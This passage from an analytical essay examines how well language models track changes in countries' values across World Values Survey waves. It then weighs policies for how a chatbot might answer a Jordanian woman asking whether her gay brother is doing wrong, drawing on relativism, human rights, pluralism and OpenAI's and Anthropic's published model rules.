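A lag measured this way can't be negative, because there is no later wave for a model to match. Random errors therefore look like lag. Picking a wave at random for each country would give an average lag of about eight years, judging by the survey dates, and would select the latest wave for about 30% of the countries. Claude matched the latest wave for 36%, GPT-5.5 for 42%, and Gemini and Qwen for about 57%. Claude's seven-year lag could therefore come largely from random error.

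The direction of the errors also doesn't fit a simple lag. Most countries in the sample had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model with an outdated picture should place them too low on both axes. Three of the models placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, but three placed them too far towards self-expression, and none placed them significantly too low on that axis.

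There is better evidence that the models understate change. Even when the prompts gave the years, all four models showed only about half to two-thirds of the change that the survey recorded in the ten countries with a clear direction. They also showed more change than the survey did in the four most stable countries, though four countries are too few to establish a pattern. A model that defaulted to moderate modernisation for every country would make both errors.

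### Testing whether models know when change happened

Such a model would also get the overall direction of change right for most countries without any information about their histories. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models placed changes in the right period.

They treated each country's path as a series of steps between waves and compared the direction of each model step with that of the real one, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They then shuffled the model's steps, so that its step for 2005–2012, for example, might be compared with the country's real step for 2012–2017. If the model's steps reflect the timing of real changes, shuffling should make the match worse.

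In this invented example, a country first becomes more secular and later becomes more self-expressive by the same amount.

| | First period | Second period | Match in order | Match when swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | More secular | More self-expressive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | Equally more of both | Equally more of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Both models get the overall direction from start to finish exactly right, but only model A has the order of events.

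In the real data, the match was better in the true order by 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, though Claude's result was barely significant. GPT-5.5's difference of 0.05 was not significant, and Qwen's was practically zero. Qwen had shown the most movement in the table above, but there was no sign that its timing matched when countries had actually moved.

The test is weak for the 26 countries with only three waves, because three waves give only two steps, which can be reordered only by swapping them. In the other 14 countries, the differences rose to 0.20 for Gemini, 0.16 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, all significant. In a separate check that left out nine countries with missing questions, only Gemini's result remained significant. But six of those nine had four waves, so this check removed many of the countries on which the test works best. Three of the models probably contain some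 information about timing, though not much.

Reversals are even harder for models to reproduce. Six countries had turned sharply back on their earlier course: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's course turned by at least 120° at the same survey wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. This happened in 4 of 24 cases, twice for Japan and once each for Indonesia and Jordan. Claude's course for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right wave but covered only 19% of the real distance.

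Without the condition on distance, the models' steps included seven sharp turns of 120° or more. Steps in random directions would produce about eight, since a third of all possible angles are that large. Most of the models' steps followed the general drift, so they weren't random, but seven turns are still little evidence that the models had learned about these reversals.

### What repeated surveys make visible

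Nobody could have found these errors without the World Values Survey. Hofstede's published scores give one figure per country and dimension, and few detailed community studies have a matching study from twenty years earlier. The critics who want to replace country scores have no comparable record of change for 40 countries. Defenders of the survey are right that using it doesn't require treating culture as fixed. Researchers make that mistake when they use one wave as a permanent target.

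The record still has only three or four points per country, so a society could change course and return between two surveys undetected. Half of the 40 paths were too uncertain to classify as stable, reversing or moving steadily. The map also reduces culture to two axes, and for some countries it rests on very few questions. Egypt's position, for instance, excludes the questions on God, abortion and homosexuality because of missing answers.

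Small changes in the questionnaire can also look like changes in values. Interviewers ask respondents to choose up to five qualities that children should learn, and by Wave 7 the list had gained "good manners". Anyone who picks it has one fewer choice left for the four qualities that count towards the map: obedience, religious faith, independence and determination. The effect partly cancels out, because two of the four count as traditional and two as secular.

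Even a real change in a country's average values doesn't mean that individuals have changed. The World Values Survey interviews new people each time, so a country can become more secular because people change their minds or because a more secular generation replaces an older one. In the second case, a 70-year-old user may think much as she did in 1999, and a model that adjusted its predictions about her to match the country's new average would be wrong.

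The two problems combine for migrants. India's survey position moved in one direction until 2012, then in almost the opposite direction by 2023. A woman who left India in 2001 was away for both shifts, while her mother lived through them. For questions about what people in India think now, a developer can put the latest survey figures and their date in the chatbot's prompt. This is safer than relying on a model that understates change even when given the year, but the chatbot still has to ask this woman what she thinks.

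## Whether a model should follow what a population values: the question on homosexuality

A developer can have recent, accurate figures for what a country's people believe and still not know whether the model should agree with them. The problem is hardest when most people condemn something that some of their neighbours and relatives do, as with the World Values Survey's question on homosexuality. That question is also one of the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, so training a model to reach a country's position on the map tends to push it towards that country's view of gay people, even if the developer didn't intend it.

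### How people in four countries answered

Interviewers ask whether homosexuality can always be justified, never be justified or something in between, and respondents answer from 1 (never) to 10 (always), according to Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025). The table uses the interview counts in the IHSN survey catalogue and leaves out people who gave no rating.

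| Country and year | Never (1) | 2–5 | 6–9 | Always (10) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2018 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Thailand, 2018 | 29% | 41% | 19% | 11% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Slovakia, 2022 | 24% | 34% | 31% | 11% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| United States, 2017 | 17% | 25% | 22% | 35% | 6.5 | 3.4 |

IHSN warns that these are counts of interviews, not estimates for whole populations. Weighting would change them somewhat, but hardly enough to close the five-point gap between Jordan and the United States.

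Only 9% of Americans chose 6 or 7, the ratings close to the American average, while more than half chose one of the two ends of the scale. In IHSN's figures for Thailand, 6% chose 4, the rating nearest the average. Slovaks were about as divided, and 7% of IHSN's Slovak sample gave no rating. In Jordan, nine in ten people gave the same answer. Some of them may have hidden a milder opinion from the interviewer, though this is unlikely to be true of most of them.

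Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) has newer figures from more than 30,000 people in 25 countries. The share who called homosexuality morally unacceptable ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. Views also differed widely within countries. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women called it unacceptable. In the United States, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics did.

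Pew also let people answer that homosexuality is not a moral issue. According to The Advocate, 37% of Americans chose this, nearly as many as the 39% who called it wrong. The World Values Survey has no such option, so someone who doesn't consider homosexuality a moral issue still has to rate how justifiable it is.

### Four ways to answer a sister

Suppose a woman in Jordan tells a chatbot that her brother is gay and asks whether he is doing wrong. The developer could choose among at least four policies. The replies below are invented.

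| Policy | Reply in Jordan | Reply in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the national average | Yes, this is never justifiable. | It is somewhat more justifiable than not. |
| Report the distribution of views | In 2018, 90% of people interviewed said it is never justifiable. | In 2017, 17% said never, 35% said always and the rest were in between. |
| Present the reasonable positions | Many religious scholars consider it a sin. Others believe that a loving relationship between adults wrongs nobody. | The same |
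| Hold to one standard everywhere | No, he is not doing wrong by being gay. | The same |

If the model adopts the average, most Jordanians get advice that matches their views, but the one in ten respondents who didn't answer "never" get advice they reject. Gay Jordanians hear the same thing from the model that they already hear from most people around them. The sister learns nothing new, and she may have asked a chatbot because she couldn't ask anyone at home.

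Reporting the distribution describes the majority view accurately and shows that some people dissent. It also helps the sister predict how her parents might react, which matters if her brother is thinking of telling them. But she asked whether he is doing wrong, and the figures don't show whether he is. Giving her the 90% figure alone may also pressure her to agree.

When the model presents the reasonable positions, it can explain the majority's view and the religious reasons for it, and it also presents the minority's view, however few people hold it. The sister can then weigh the arguments herself. The drawback is that her brother's life becomes a topic for debate.

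If a model applies one standard everywhere, gay people get the same answer in Amman as in Stockholm. Most Jordanians would learn that a foreign company considers their morality mistaken. The sister gets a clear answer, though if she is devout she may stop trusting the chatbot. A company could also consistently tell everyone that homosexuality is wrong, so defenders of this policy need an argument for their particular standard as well as for consistency.

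A model should mention some local facts under any policy. Same-sex relations are a crime in Nigeria, so a chatbot that encouraged a man there to come out but didn't mention the law would be giving dangerous advice. A model can take such facts into account without adopting the values behind them.

### From a survey result to moral advice

The argument for adopting the national average has two premises and a conclusion:

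1. About 90% of Jordanians say that homosexuality is never justifiable.
2. A model should give moral advice that matches the majority view in the user's country.
3. So the model should tell the sister that her brother is doing wrong.

The survey supports only the first premise. The second is a moral claim, which no number of interviews could establish. David Hume made the general point in the 18th century, when he complained that writers on morality moved from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

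One way to test the second premise is to apply it to other questions. Pew Research Center reports that 59% of Kenyans called divorce morally wrong in 2013 and 30% in 2025, while in India the share rose from 53% to 65%. A model that followed the majority would have told a Kenyan woman in 2013 that divorcing her husband was wrong, and would tell her now that it isn't, even if nothing about her marriage had changed. It would also have to condemn wife-beating less firmly in Kenya, where survey respondents disagree about it, than in countries where almost everyone says it is "never" justifiable. Few supporters of cultural alignment would accept that, so they must have some further principle for deciding which majority views a model should follow.

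Wedgwood and colleagues call a large move towards a country's answers "strong" alignment, but explicitly take no position on whether it is desirable.

Moral relativism doesn't supply the missing premise. In one common form, it holds that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some group. "He is doing wrong" could be true by Jordanian standards and false by Swedish ones. But the brother might be a Jordanian, a Muslim and a student in Berlin, and relativism doesn't determine which group's standards apply to him. A group's standards also include more than its average answer to one question. Norms of mercy, privacy and family loyalty might lead many Jordanians to answer the sister more gently than they answered the survey interviewer.

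Relativism about the brother's conduct also leaves open what the company should do. In 1972 the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised a popular version of relativism, which holds that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and that people in one society are therefore wrong to interfere with the values of another. The second claim uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, which the first rules out. A relativist can avoid the contradiction by arguing that deference is right by the standards of the developer's own society. But many people in that society also believe in equal treatment for gay people, so its standards also provide a reason not to defer.

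### Self-determination and cultural imposition

A better argument for following local values rests on self-determination and doesn't require relativism. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, begins with the right of all peoples to freely pursue their cultural development. Yet OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) acknowledges that only a small number of countries can develop the most advanced models themselves. If companies in those countries have their models give the companies' own moral verdicts everywhere, they influence how people elsewhere think about family and religion, even though those people never voted for this.

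The executive board of the American Anthropological Association raised this worry in 1947, when it asked the United Nations how a declaration of human rights could apply to everyone instead of expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. The developers' own countries are divided too. Since 39% of Americans call homosexuality wrong, an American company that treats the opposite view as settled is also taking a side in a disagreement among Americans.

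This is a strong case against lecturing Jordanians, but a much weaker one for having a model condemn the brother. Interviewers asked respondents whether homosexuality is justifiable, but not whether a chatbot should pass that judgement on to a worried sister. People who disapprove of homosexuality may still want a chatbot to stay out of family matters. Developers could ask people about this directly, and the answers would be far more relevant than the ones they use now.

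It is also not always clear which side is imposing its values. British colonial governments introduced many of the laws against sex between men that some politicians now defend as local tradition. Gay people also share in their society's right to shape its culture.

### Universal rights and the protection of minorities

Universalists start with the person who has most to lose, and argue that rights could not protect that person if the majority's disapproval were a reason to withdraw them. The UN Human Rights Committee took this view in 1994 in *Toonen v. Australia*. Tasmania still criminalised sex between men, and its authorities argued that moral questions were for Tasmanians to decide. The committee denied that moral issues are exclusively a domestic concern, and found that the law violated the right to privacy.

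On this view, the survey figures are a reason not to defer to the majority. Where 96% of people disapprove of homosexuality, a gay man has few people he can safely confide in, so a chatbot that repeats the majority's verdict harms him more than it would in a country where he could easily find another opinion.

The *Toonen* decision, however, limits what states may do without establishing that homosexuality is morally right. A believer can consistently consider homosexuality a sin and oppose punishing it. Human rights therefore give a company firm grounds for refusing, in every country, to help someone expose or threaten the brother, but weaker grounds for telling the sister that her religion is mistaken.

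Governments also disagree about how far these rights extend. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on sexual orientation by 23 votes to 19. Universalists can reply that a right doesn't depend on a vote, but then they have to argue for the right itself instead of relying on international agreement.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralists try to avoid choosing one verdict for everybody. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can do this:

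- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that are acceptable in public debate.
- Steerable pluralism: the model can answer from a particular perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism: over many conversations, the model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population.

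Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but when people ask for advice, it leaves the answer each person gets to chance. Reporting the distribution avoids this, because everyone who asks sees all the figures.

With a steerable model, the sister can ask what Islamic scholars teach, and then how a gay Muslim might reply. Letting her choose the perspective respects her beliefs without guessing them from her country. A model that adopts the national average is also being steered, but by the developer, and she may not know. One drawback of steerability is that people may ask only for views they already hold. The developer also has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

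Supporters of Overton pluralism can draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that free people who reason honestly will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live. If he is right, the disagreement over homosexuality needn't mean that one side is stupid or wicked, and a company that serves people on both sides has good reason to leave the judgement to them.

But someone has to decide which positions are reasonable. Rawls tied reasonableness to a willingness to live with others on fair terms, as free and equal citizens. By that test, a model could include the view that homosexuality is a sin but that gay people should have equal rights. It would leave out the view that somebody should beat the brother, however many people held it. This test is itself a moral standard, and quite close to the universalists'.

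People can also disagree about whether a question is open. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people. Hardly anyone today would want a model to present both sides on whether a mixed-race couple is doing wrong. People who think homosexuality is just as clearly acceptable will find a balanced answer insulting, while those who consider it a sin will see any less balanced answer as biased.

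### Testing a model for one culture or many

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (April 2026), Branco, Silva and colleagues object that a test that gives a model a single position on a map is poorly suited to a model that can present many perspectives. They argue that comparing models with survey statistics implies that a model can handle at most one culture, which need not be true. They also point out that surveys divide people by class and education, while what a group considers its culture often cuts across both. For instance, Portuguese people of every level of education love fado music.

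The objection is strong against scores for unprompted models, because no model can be close to both Jordan and Sweden on the map, but the same model could be useful to people in both. It is weaker against forecasting tests, in which researchers ask one model about many countries in turn.

As an alternative, Branco and colleagues built a test of 327 factual questions on Portugal, written in European Portuguese by nine students who live there. The questions usually don't name the country. One asks what year the republican revolution took place, so the model has to infer which revolution the user means. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

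| Model | Correct, question only | Correct, told to assume Portuguese culture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 78% |
| Gervásio 70B (Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese) | 40% | 61% |
| Llama 70B | 26% | 63% |

Branco and colleagues regard the instruction as help that inflates the scores. But Gemini's result also supports their claim that one model can handle several cultures, since a short instruction more than doubled its score. Gervásio's lead over Llama disappears once both models are told which country the question is about. Gervásio's extra training seems mainly to have changed which culture its answers reflect by default.

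The test can't help with the sister's question because its guidelines require every question to have one correct, factual answer. Their example of an unsuitable question is who is right in the debate over legalising abortion. A model could know Portuguese history well and still give a Portuguese family bad advice.

### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can't override "root" rules, but even hints in the context can override "guidelines", the lowest level. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, adapting a model to a country may override only guidelines, except to comply with the law.

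Under one of the protected rules, the model should assume an objective point of view. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists this rule at user level, so the sister could still ask explicitly for one side's view. OpenAI says localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. It is less clear whether this limit covers moral verdicts, which are not obviously facts, and the same post calls for AI that reflects local norms and values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality very broadly.

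Other rules apply more directly to the brother. OpenAI's red lines forbid using its models for persecution anywhere. A root rule on fairness forbids showing preference based on protected traits when helping users make decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. A strict reading would stop a model from judging a gay brother's relationship more harshly than a straight brother's. A religious conservative would answer that the difference is morally relevant, and the rule does require the model to consider relevant context.

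ChatGPT may therefore leave out material that presents homosexuality favourably in a country where the law forbids it, but not where only public opinion opposes it. OpenAI promises to tell the user what type of information it removed and why. It encourages outside developers to follow the rule on localisation but doesn't require them to, so a local company could use the same model to build a chatbot that defers more to local opinion, within the root rules. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

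Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude, Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. It also included an instruction to prefer answers that non-Western audiences were unlikely to find offensive. In Jordan, these two parts of the constitution could conflict on homosexuality.

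The 2026 version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no moral consensus, and by default to keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself. Anthropic writes that it hopes people from many ethical traditions will find Claude open-minded and "culturally savvy" (quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi). It has also begun to consult religious, philosophical and cultural communities about the moral formation of its models.

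Both companies' rules come closest to presenting the reasonable positions, and neither uses a national average as a guide. But a rule about moral consensus has to specify whose consensus counts. Only 5% of Germans call homosexuality unacceptable, while 96% of Nigerians do, so the two countries are close to opposite consensuses. A model that uses the consensus in the user's country will give the majority view in each. A model that uses worldwide consensus will treat the question as open everywhere, including for a German who finds the question offensive.
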